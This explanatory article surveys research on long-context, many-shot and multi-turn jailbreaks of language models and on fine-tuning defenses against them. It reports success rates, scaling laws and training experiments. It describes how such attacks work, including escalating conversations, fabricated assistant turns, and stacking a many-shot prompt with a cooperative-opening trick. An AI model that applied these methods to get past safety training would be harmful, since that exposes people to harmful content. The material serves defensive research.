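# Training language models to resist many-shot, long-context and multi-turn jailbreaks

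## How long conversations and long prompts get past refusal training

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Learning to predict text does not train a model to turn down harmful requests, so developers add refusal training, in which the model learns to decline requests for things like weapon instructions or harassment. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something this training taught it to refuse.

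Many jailbreaks are short, such as a role-play scenario or a string of odd characters at the end of a question, but others depend on length. An attacker may fill one prompt with hundreds of made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, work toward a harmful goal over many turns, or give the model a false record of what it has already said. Since 2024, developers and academic groups have tried to train models to resist these attacks.

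### What the model receives, and how training changes it

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. Early windows were too small for some long attacks. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tried a prompt with 128 examples on GPT-4, but it came to about 33,000 tokens and the standard window was 8,000. They had to switch to a version with a 32,000-token window and cut the examples to 100. Later models accept far longer prompts.

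A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, in which special markers called role tags show which parts came from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. It keeps no separate memory of its earlier replies and processes the whole exchange again at every turn. If someone has altered one of those replies, the text may contain no sign of it.

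In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a model shown ten English sentences with their French translations will translate an eleventh.

Most of the training in this field uses one of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make the desired replies in example conversations more probable. Preference training, usually direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same conversation and trains the model to favor the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score called a reward, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more probable. The reward may come from a second model that checks for harmful content or from a simple rule.

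### Four ways to attack through length

A shot is one example question and answer placed in the prompt before the real request. A many-shot jailbreak strings together dozens to hundreds of shots in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends with the attacker's own request. Given enough shots, the model continues the pattern. The number needed varies a lot. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), attacks on the small model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 14% of the time with 32 shots, 22% with 64 and 92% with 128, while the success rate on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B was 0% even with 2,048. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that success rose with the number of harmful examples on all seven image-and-text models tested, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Success fell when a larger share of the examples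 in the prompt were harmless.

Multi-turn jailbreaks spread the attack over several turns, each of which may look harmless. The best-known pattern is Crescendo, which Russinovich and his colleagues at Microsoft described in 2024. It opens with a general question on the topic and escalates in small steps, each building on the model's last answer, until a final turn asks for the harmful content. The pattern exploits the model's tendency to follow recent text, especially text it produced itself. In one test on Llama 2 70B, the team used a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word, and judged compliance by the first word of the reply. The probability of compliance was 99.9% after two preparatory questions and 17.3% without the first of them. It fell below 1% when both questions were kept but the last message named the swear word instead of referring to the model's own text.

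In a fabricated history, the attacker writes earlier assistant turns that the model never produced. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people who reach a model through its programming interface (API) may be able to edit prior assistant replies, while users of an ordinary chat window generally cannot. The line between this attack and a many-shot prompt is blurry, since the examples in a many-shot prompt also contain assistant replies that no assistant gave. Russinovich and colleagues distinguish the two by scope, describing a many-shot prompt as over a hundred unrelated examples and a fabricated history as a simulated conversation leading up to one request.

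In the last kind of attack, the attacker places a harmful request in very long material, such as documents or code, and needs no examples of bad behavior. The attack relies on refusal weakening as the text grows. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) use a small-scale version they call crowding, in which a mass of text obscures the harmful part of a prompt. Inputs also get long without an attacker, because models that operate browsers and terminals take in a lot of text that is not conversation.

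### Why refusals learned on single questions do not carry over

Li and colleagues observe that refusal training often uses short, single-turn conversations, where the harm is plain in one message. In a multi-turn attack, the harm can be spread across messages so that none is clearly harmful alone. According to Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, this is why models that reliably refuse a harmful question asked directly fail far more often when the same request is split across turns. A model trained on single-turn data has had little training in refusing on the eighth turn after seven friendly, harmless answers. Refusal behavior is also concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, so a conversation that makes a cooperative opening natural can prevent the refusal before anything harmful appears.

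Many-shot prompts rely on in-context learning, which developers want to keep. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that harmful examples move the model's internal representation of the final question away from the region associated with refusal, much as a small amount of fine-tuning would. If that account is right, a long enough prompt partly undoes safety training while it remains in context.

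Multi-turn attacks can also get past defenses that go beyond ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful text, held a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on the same defense succeeded. The size of the gap is approximate because the two figures come from different experiments, and the model that scored the Crescendo attacks did not always apply the paper's definition of success.

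Multi-turn training data is also hard to make, because each step of an attack depends on the target model's last reply. A fixed set of dialogues therefore fits only the model that produced it. Russinovich and colleagues proposed generating new dialogues with their automated attacker, Crescendomation.

### How researchers count a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having obtained harmful content. The judge may be a person, a classifier built to spot harmful text, or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Two choices can change the rate a lot.

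Attack success rates depend partly on how successes are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three measures: the average over all attempts, the share of goals for which any of several attempts succeeds, and the share for which any of several variants of the attack succeeds. Automated Crescendo had ten tries at each of 50 harmful tasks against GPT-4. It succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on average and at least once on 98% of the tasks, and the second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again.

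The other choice is which judge to use. Early judges searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success, even nonsense. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the same unchanged requests many times and got a success rate of 100% with a phrase check, 50% with a language model as judge and about 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the judge can also reverse which model looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

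Some of this disagreement comes from judging errors. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as judge, sometimes acknowledged that a reply had done the harmful task but declined to call it a success because that would violate its own safety rules. Judges also differ over what should count as a success. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted partial answers, and harmful text unrelated to the request, where human reviewers did not. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, apply a strict standard, counting only replies that earn the worst grade on a ten-point scale. Ma and colleagues compared several model judges on the same replies and found only moderate agreement between any two. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a drop within one paper, under one judge, is better evidence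 than a low rate alone.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids the judge altogether. The researcher fixes a particular response, reads off the probability the model gives to it and takes minus the logarithm:

NLL = −log p(response | prompt)

A higher negative log-likelihood (NLL) for a harmful response is safer because it means the model is less likely to produce that response. A response with a probability of one in a hundred has an NLL of about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), and one with a probability of one in a thousand has an NLL of about 6.9. NLL can therefore show that a model is becoming more likely to comply long before it gives a harmful answer, but measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide. On many-shot prompts, the NLL of the harmful response falls along a power law as the number of shots increases. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*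 (2025) reproduced this pattern on Llama 3.1 8B.

### The 2024 human red-teaming study

Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, showed the gap clearly by testing four defenses built on Meta's Llama 3 8B against 240 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a standard test set. RR (a circuit-breaker method) and the commercial CYGNET act on the model's internal activity, LAT trains against disturbances inside the network, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply. Experienced red-teamers attacked the models through a plain chat interface. Up to three people tried each behavior, each for at most 30 minutes and without knowing about the others' attempts. A claimed success counted only if both human reviewers and GPT-4o confirmed it, so the human figures are conservative.

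For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defenses and counted a behavior as elicited if any of the six succeeded.

| Defense | Human red-teamers | Six automated attacks, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (its developers' own figure) |

Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense. The CYGNET row is hard to compare with the others because CYGNET's developers may have tested it under a different system prompt.

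Of the successful attacks on HarmBench behaviors, 91.62% needed more than one turn. The study cannot show how much of the gap between human and automated attacks came from the extra turns, because the human attackers could also improvise and choose among three settings for the randomness of the model's replies. The automated attacks had one message each, though some had access to the model's internals. Nobody tested humans restricted to a single message, which Li and colleagues suggest for later work. The results do show that a single-digit success rate for automated attacks is a poor guide to what a patient person can do in half an hour.

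The red-teamers also described drawbacks of the defenses. One reported that RR could produce gibberish when asked something as harmless as what doctors do, because the answer would at some point mention disease. Another, writing about LAT, judged all these models too safe to be worth using. A defense can achieve a low attack success rate through over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

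The successful attacks, minus some sensitive material, became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set (MHJ), which has 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. It contains the attackers' messages but not the models' replies, so later researchers replay the messages against a new model. This is a weaker test than a live attacker, who can adapt to the model's answers. Even so, when Ma and colleagues ran the set in 2026 on two small models with no added defense, Llama 3.1 8B answered safely on only 38.0% of it and Qwen3-8B on 22.3%.

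### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Commercial models showed the same weakness in 2025. Kuo and colleagues ran three automated multi-turn attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with no added defense. The attacks succeeded on average 83.3% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 84.7% against o4-mini, even with a strict threshold for counting an attack as successful.

In a later audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which they ran on a local workstation. Each model received 100 single-turn jailbreak prompts, drawn mostly from more than 40 public sources such as forums, code repositories and academic papers, and 1,000 conversations that each split a harmful goal over four polite messages. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the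 replies, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

| Model | Single-turn success (100 prompts) | Four-turn success (1,000 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |

Four of the six models refused every single-turn prompt, but attack success rates against those four ranged from 5.0% to 75.7% when the attack took four turns. The single-turn results therefore did not distinguish the more vulnerable models from the less vulnerable ones.

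The two columns are not strictly comparable, as Pratap and colleagues warn. The prompts differ from the conversations, and developers may already have trained against publicly circulating jailbreaks. The audit's main purpose was to test add-on defenses, so a monitor watched the four-turn conversations for signs of attack. The monitor probably lowered the figures little, if at all, because it failed to flag 87.9% of the successful attacks, and the table still counts the ones it flagged as successes. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, by the kind of confidence interval the audit uses, so the true rise for OLMo-3.1 may be very small. The rises for Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek-r1 are far too large to be due to chance. Pratap and colleagues attribute them to safety training tuned only to single-turn refusals. That explanation fits the numbers, but the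 audit could not test it because it did not change the models' training.

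## Anthropic's 2024 attempt to train away many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) named the attack and reported attempts to train models against it. The researchers worked mostly at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They released the paper in April 2024 and presented a revised version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. Earlier researchers had shown that a handful of fake examples could sometimes get a model to misbehave. Over 2023 the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which let attackers use hundreds of examples.

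The team found that training raised the number of examples an attacker needed. It did not change how quickly refusals weakened as examples were added, so a long enough prompt should still work.

### What the attack achieved

The team generated hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers, using a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. They shuffled these pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real request at the end and sent the whole text to the target model as a single message.

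Anthropic's researchers tested the attack in three settings. The first used requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories. The second used yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. The third used 568 harmless questions, for example about Cantonese opera, placed after examples in which the assistant answered such questions with abuse. Claude 2.0, given about a dozen labelled examples, judged the replies to the policy-breaking requests, and it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies.

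The success rates for Claude 2.0 on the policy-breaking requests rose steeply with the number of shots:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

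Anil and colleagues say that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256, which slightly simplifies their results. At 205 shots, between a quarter and three fifths of the policy-breaking requests still failed, depending on the category. Insults were much easier to obtain, with the success rate passing 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256. Success rates on the policy-breaking requests were still climbing when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

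Other companies' models had the same weakness. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give bad answers nearly 100% of the time. These questions are an easier target than written instructions for a crime, since the model only has to answer yes or no. A separate part of the team also ran the attack on Claude 2.0, using its own code and the HarmBench test set. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the behaviors, while the best of the other attacks that HarmBench's makers had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

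The examples did not have to match the topic of the real request. When the request concerned deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones. In most other categories the mismatch weakened the attack, though adding examples still strengthened it. A developer therefore probably can't defend a model by training it on only a few sensitive topics.

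### The power law

The team also measured the NLL of harmful responses and found that it fell along a power law as the number of shots *n* rose:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the curve's starting height and equals the NLL at one shot when K is zero. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as the attacker adds examples. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of examples grows.

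When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

log NLL = log C − α · log n

The line has an intercept of log C and a slope of −α, hence the terms "intercept" and "exponent" in the literature, though some of the paper's captions and later papers call α the slope. When K is zero, each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α). If α is 0.5, that cuts the NLL by about 29%, whether going from 1 shot to 2 or from 100 to 200. Each new example matters less than the one before it, but the total effect has no limit. With a positive K, the line bends and levels off.

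The team summed the NLL over every token in the answer, so its size depends heavily on the test. A paragraph-long harmful response has an NLL in the hundreds, while a one-word answer can have an NLL below 0.01. NLLs are therefore comparable only within one test, between different numbers of shots or stages of training. The NLL is also only a proxy for harm, because a model could become less likely to give the exact wording the team measured and still comply in other words.

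The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the intercept. Anil and colleagues treat it as the likelihood of a harmful response with no examples, but the formula has no finite value when *n* is zero. An appendix gives a modified version, the bounded power law, which replaces *n* with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is a fitted constant. This version is finite at zero shots and fits better when there are few examples, though Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameter might explain some of the improvement.

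The power law fitted every harmful behavior the team tried. The four categories of policy-breaking requests had similar exponents despite their very different content. In-context learning on six harmless question-answering tests also followed power laws, which supports the team's view that the attack is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful examples.

### What it takes to stop the attack

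The law gives the number of shots an attacker needs. Suppose that harmful replies start to appear when the NLL falls to some threshold T. Solving for *n* gives:

n = (C / (T − K))^(1/α)

The numbers below are made up for illustration, with T set at 10.

| Change | C | α | K | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Double C | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| Halve α | 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
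| Raise K to 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 400 |
| Raise K to 9 | 100 | 0.5 | 9 | 10,000 |
| Raise K to 10 or more | 100 | 0.5 | 10+ | The attack never works |

Doubling C forces the attacker to use a prompt four times as long, while halving α forces them to use one a hundred times as long. If α fell to zero, extra examples would have no effect. A high enough K would stop the attack at every length, even if the curve fell steeply at first.

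These differences matter because prompts must fit in the context window. The longest prompts in the study average roughly 300 tokens per example. At that size, 100 shots take about 30,000 tokens, 400 take about 120,000, and 10,000 take about 3 million.

### Larger models learned the pattern faster

The team also attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given NLL and had larger exponents. Anthropic called this particularly concerning in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, because larger models are potentially the most harmful.

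The company's explanation is that larger models are usually better at in-context learning. If so, this weakness could grow as models improve, unlike weaknesses that come from a model misunderstanding a request.

The evidence that larger models learn faster in context is mixed, however, even in Anthropic's own data. In an appendix, the team fitted a joint law for shots and model size to an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights. The law has the same exponent at every size, and larger models differ only in having a lower floor. It fitted two ordinary tests, on common misconceptions and school-level arithmetic, so larger models did not learn faster on those tasks, but it failed on the psychopathy questions.

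In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, which tested later models, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models was by far the more resistant. This suggests that size alone is a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is, but it does not refute the Claude result, because the two Qwen2.5 models may also differ in their safety training.

### Ordinary safety training

The simplest fix would be more of the training developers already do. To test this, the team measured the many-shot curve at several points during a model's ordinary SFT and RL on conversations between people and an assistant. This data did not yet include many-shot attacks. They tracked insults during both kinds of training and deceptive content during RL.

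In all three cases the intercept rose during training, so the model became less likely to give a harmful response to a prompt with few examples. But the exponent did not fall, so each added example weakened the refusals as fast as before.

The team checked whether the large rise in the intercept during RL was real. RL might have made the model put nearly all its probability on one favorite reply, which would give every other reply a higher NLL and make the model look safer even if it had learned nothing about harm. To test for this, the team recalculated the insult curve for Claude 2.0 at six settings of the temperature, which spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them, between 0.7 and 1.9. The most favorable temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the rise during RL, so most of that rise must have had another cause.

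### Supervised training on the attack itself

Next, the team trained a model directly on many-shot attacks. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 examples followed by a final question. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight combinations, and the desired final reply was harmless in all of them. In one combination, for instance, the examples showed an assistant giving harmful answers to harmful questions, and the model learned to reply safely to a harmful final question. The team included prompts with harmless examples because they wanted the model to keep its ability to use long inputs.

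Most of the material came from datasets Anthropic had already used to teach models which replies people prefer. A model without safety training wrote both the attack prompts and the harmful answers. The longest training run used about 1.07 billion tokens.

The team then tested prompts with up to 30 examples, three times the longest in training. As training went on, the NLL of a harmful response to a short prompt rose, but the exponent stayed about the same. This was true for examples with harmful questions and for examples with harmless questions and harmful answers. The curve did flatten on prompts with harmless examples. Training made harmful responses to short prompts less likely, but the model still picked up harmful behavior from the examples in longer ones.

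### Reinforcement learning on the attack

Unlike SFT, RL can also penalize the harmful replies a model produces. The team replaced the harmlessness prompts in Anthropic's usual RL mix with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. These attacks sometimes worked on the model at the start of training. When they did, a preference model, which scores replies according to human judgments, gave the harmful reply a low score.

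The April 2024 version of the paper says this experiment started from a pre-RL copy of Claude Instant, an earlier and smaller Anthropic model. The NeurIPS version describes the starting point as "a smaller Claude 2.0 instance" and doesn't explain the change. Both descriptions suggest a model smaller than the main Claude 2.0.

Up to 200 steps of RL raised the intercept without changing the exponent, as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had. Varying the share of many-shot prompts in the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference. K did not shift significantly during SFT or RL, so training did not raise the curve's floor either.

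| Training | What the model trained on | Intercept | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT and RL | General conversations with an assistant | Rose | Did not fall |
| Targeted SFT | Harmless replies to prompts with 1 to 10 shots | Rose | Largely unchanged |
| Targeted RL | General conversations plus attacks of up to 10 shots | Rose | Unchanged |

The agreement between these experiments is good evidence that the pattern is real, at least for Anthropic's models and methods of the time. But the supervised experiment tested the trained model on at most 30 shots, so the claim that training fails at any length depends on the power law holding beyond that point, as it did up to hundreds of shots for models without this training. The paper presents the training results as plotted curves, without error bars or a list of fitted exponents, so a small drop in the exponent would be hard to rule out.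 The models and training data are also private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments exactly.

Anthropic described the result more strongly in its public summary, writing that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak" and that harmful outputs eventually appeared as prompts grew longer. The published training curves show only the probabilities of harmful responses, not success rates at longer lengths.

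### Why a higher intercept only delays the attack

Anil and colleagues conclude that none of these methods gives lasting protection. A higher intercept does help, and can help a lot. On the logarithmic scale of the straight-line version, each unit added to the intercept multiplies the number of shots needed by e^(1/α). With α at 0.5, adding one unit multiplies the number of shots by about 7.4, and adding two multiplies it by about 55. This is the exponential increase in the number of shots that Anil and colleagues describe.

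Raising the intercept without changing the exponent could be enough for a model with a fixed, limited context window. A developer could raise the intercept until the attack needs more tokens than the window holds, such as 120,000 tokens for a 100,000-token window.

The first problem with this plan is that developers keep lengthening context windows. In April 2024 Anthropic noted that some models could already take in a million tokens or more, enough for about 3,300 examples of 300 tokens each. In the illustrative case with α at 0.5 and K at zero, C would have to rise from 100 to about 580 to keep the NLL above 10 across the whole window. Each further tenfold increase in the window would require C to rise by another factor of about 3.2. Safety training that was adequate could therefore become inadequate when a developer extends the window, even if nothing else about the model changes.

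The second problem is that attackers can lower the intercept. The team combined the many-shot prompt with an older jailbreak that pushes the model to begin its reply cooperatively, and placed it in every example. The combined attack was more likely to get a harmful response at every length tested. In the worked example, training that doubles C raises the number of shots an attacker needs from 100 to 400. If a second jailbreak halves C again, the attacker needs only 100, as before the training. Changes to the prompt's format can also shift the intercept.

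Not every combination helped the attacker. The team also added an adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters that an algorithm had tuned to break refusals. It made harmful responses far more likely when the prompt had no examples but had a much smaller effect on longer prompts. The team suspected that the string worked only in certain positions, so they tuned a new one on prompts that already contained ten examples. Its effect did not depend strongly on the number of examples. Attackers would therefore have to find combinations that work. However, the cooperative-opening trick needs no access to a model's internals, and the team found it in earlier published work.

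Anthropic said the simplest way to block the attack completely would be to shorten the context window, but this would also take away the benefit of long inputs for other users. The company had more success with methods that screen or alter a prompt before it reaches the model.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Researchers at Stanford tested a similar idea with a different kind of curve. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as if it were inferring which of several tasks a prompt belongs to. The model starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each task before seeing any examples. Each example then shifts probability toward the task that fits it best.

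Reduced to two tasks, answering harmfully and answering safely, the arithmetic is short. After *n* examples, the odds that the prompt calls for harmful answers are:

odds(n) = starting odds × r^n

Here r is how strongly one example favors the harmful task over the safe one. Suppose the starting odds are one in a million and each example multiplies them by 1.1. The odds reach even after about 145 examples. If safety training cut the starting odds to one in a billion, they would reach even after about 217. These numbers are also invented, but they show how an attacker might need only 72 more examples to overcome a thousandfold reduction in the starting odds.

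This is less hopeful than the power law, under which a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples an attack needs instead of adding to it. Under both laws, training that only changes the intercept leaves the attack possible, and lasting protection requires changing how much the model learns from each example.

Arora and colleagues first tested their Bayesian curve on small models that they trained from scratch on artificial data, where they knew the right answers. All the candidate curves, including Anthropic's power law, fitted the full data about equally well. When the researchers fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the normalized error was 0.049 for the Bayesian curve, 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for a logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law. On models that had gone through further training, they tested only how well each curve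 fitted the full data, and the Bayesian curve did slightly worse than the others. The evidence therefore does not settle which curve is right, and it gives some reason for caution about using measurements at 30 shots to predict what happens at thousands.

They then trained the small models further to favor one task over the others. Modest amounts of this training strongly changed the priors but left the models' knowledge of each task mostly intact, which fits Anthropic's finding. With enough training, however, the models also became worse at picking up the disfavored tasks from examples, though larger models needed more training to reach that point. This hints that heavier training might succeed where lighter training fails, although a small model and an artificial task are very different from a commercial chatbot.

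The same group compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has no safety training, with the safety-trained Instruct version. Safety training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but the model learned that behavior from examples as readily as before. This result, from a model anyone can download, matches Anthropic's first. The comparison does not test Anthropic's other results, because Meta's ordinary training differs from training on many-shot attacks.

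### What Anthropic left open

Anil and colleagues write that their results do not rule out better outcomes from fundamentally different fine-tuning methods. An effective method would have to lower the exponent or raise K on harmful tasks. They expect this to be difficult without damaging the model in other ways, and elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that a complete fix may not exist.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of training choices. The attacks in the targeted training had at most 10 examples, so the results don't show what training on prompts with 50 or several hundred examples would do. Both targeted experiments used Anthropic's own models. A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reported that fine-tuning on longer attacks lowered the exponent of a small open-weight model.

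## A 2025 fine-tuning experiment that flattened the many-shot curve

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery published *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* in April 2025. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study the year before. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. Afterwards the many-shot curve no longer fell on three of their four test sets, and on the fourth it fell about half as fast. Anthropic's targeted training had raised the curve for harmful examples without flattening it.

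The evidence covers attacks of up to 48 shots. The paper's estimate for longer attacks is based on a context window of 8,192 tokens, about a sixteenth of the model's actual window.

### What went into the training

In the training attacks, an assistant either answered harmful questions (a set the paper calls Harmful1) or insulted the user (Insults, built from Anthropic's material). To make an attack, Ackerman and Panickssery picked one question at random as the final request and put other question-answer pairs in front of it. They then replaced the bad answer to the final question with a refusal or a reply without insults, so every training attack ended with the assistant breaking the pattern.

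The Insults attacks had 8 to 65 shots. The Harmful1 attacks had 8 to 49, the most the pair thought would reliably fit in the context window. They made 24 attacks of each length. If they used every length in both ranges, that comes to 2,400 attacks, more than half of the training set.

Half of the attacks used Llama's real role tags, so the fake exchanges looked like earlier turns of the conversation. The other half put the whole dialogue into a single user message and marked the speakers with invented tags. A company that hosts a model can strip the real tags from user input, which would force an attacker to make up substitutes. Some prompts kept the same invented tags throughout and others changed them between examples, which made little difference.

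The rest of the data was harmless. It consisted of everyday and science conversations of varying length, included so that the model would keep its normal manner, and a few number-sequence tasks solvable only by working out a pattern from examples. In later tests, the tuned model kept its ability to learn from harmless examples.

In their main experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model only on the final reply to each attack prompt, with the fake harmful answers serving as context. They adjusted every layer in a single pass through the data at a low learning rate (10⁻⁶). They stopped at about 4,000 examples because gains on held-out data had levelled off at that point in pilot runs.

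The experiment's 4,000 training examples, at up to 8,192 tokens each, total at most 33 million tokens, while Anthropic's longest supervised run used about 1.07 billion. It is therefore unlikely that Anthropic failed to change the exponent because it had too little training data.

### How the slopes changed

For each test set, the two researchers took 100 final questions and measured the NLL of a harmful answer when the question was preceded by 0 to 48 shots, in steps of two. Each longer prompt contained the shorter one plus more examples, so the points on a curve differed only in length. They then fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its slope is the negative of the exponent, and a positive slope means that adding examples makes the harmful answer less likely.

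Two of the test sets, Harmful1 and Insults, used held-out examples of the kinds in the training data. The other two, Harmful2 and Harmful3, came from sources that the training had not used. These are the results for attacks with real role tags:

| Test set | In training? | Intercept before | Intercept after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | Yes | 1.07 | 1.25 | −0.056 | −0.029 |
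| Harmful2 | No | 1.48 | 1.43 | −0.032 | +0.036 |
| Harmful3 | No | 1.54 | 1.43 | −0.036 | +0.006 |
| Insults | Yes | 2.10 | 2.26 | −0.057 | +0.003 |

Before the training, adding examples made the harmful answer more likely on all four sets. Afterwards, the line was flat on Insults, where the confidence interval includes zero. It rose slightly on Harmful3 and clearly on Harmful2. Both of those sets were new to the model, so it cannot simply have memorized which questions to refuse. With invented tags, the tuned model's slopes were similar, at −0.033, +0.010, +0.003 and +0.027, in the order of the table.

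The one remaining decline is on Harmful1, which is odd because the model had trained on that set. By judges' ratings, Harmful1 was also the easiest of the three question sets for getting harmful answers from the untuned model, so it may have been the hardest to fix. The paper's numbers aren't enough to tell whether this is the reason.

Unlike in Anthropic's experiments, the intercept did not rise on every dataset: it rose on Harmful1 and Insults but fell slightly on the two unfamiliar sets, so short attacks became slightly easier there. In a check with 4 shots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 93% of the tuned model's replies on Harmful3 and 97% of the untuned model's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

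### What the models wrote at 48 shots

Ackerman and Panickssery also had both models write replies to the longest attacks. Those had 48 shots, or 28 for Harmful3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo each judged whether a reply went against the usual safety training of chatbots. The table gives the share of replies they found appropriate, again for attacks with real tags:

| Test set | Untuned (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Tuned (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Untuned (GPT-4 Turbo) | Tuned (GPT-4 Turbo) |
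|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 56% | 98% | 54% | 98% |
| Harmful2 | 71% | 99% | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful3 | 79% | 96% | 78% | 96% |
| Insults | 4% | 100% | 3% | 97% |

The two judges agree closely, and the gains are far too large to be due to chance. The change on Insults is the most striking. With no examples, the untuned model behaved properly 98% of the time. Four examples of a rude assistant cut that to 58%, and 48 examples cut it to 4%. After the training, the model behaved properly 98% of the time with 4 examples and between 97% and 100% of the time with 48.

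The test was not especially demanding, however. Each model gave one reply per prompt and always chose the most probable next token, so the results don't show how the models would hold up against an attacker who sends the same prompt many times. Each percentage is also based on only 100 replies, and 2 failures in 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The judges looked only for unsafe replies, so a useless reply could still have passed, although the sample replies in the paper are coherent refusals that identify the problem with the request.

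### The projected point of failure

The tuned model's curve still fell on Harmful1, so a long enough attack should eventually work. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks on this set begin when the fitted line drops to about 1.0. They based this on the untuned model, which behaved near-perfectly at 48 shots with invented tags and replied appropriately 94% of the time at 4 shots with real tags. They expected the tuned model to reach 1.0 at about 256 (2⁸) shots. That would take about 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window.

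Their figure follows from the table if the slope is the change in the line each time the number of shots doubles:

n = 2^((intercept − 1.0) / steepness)

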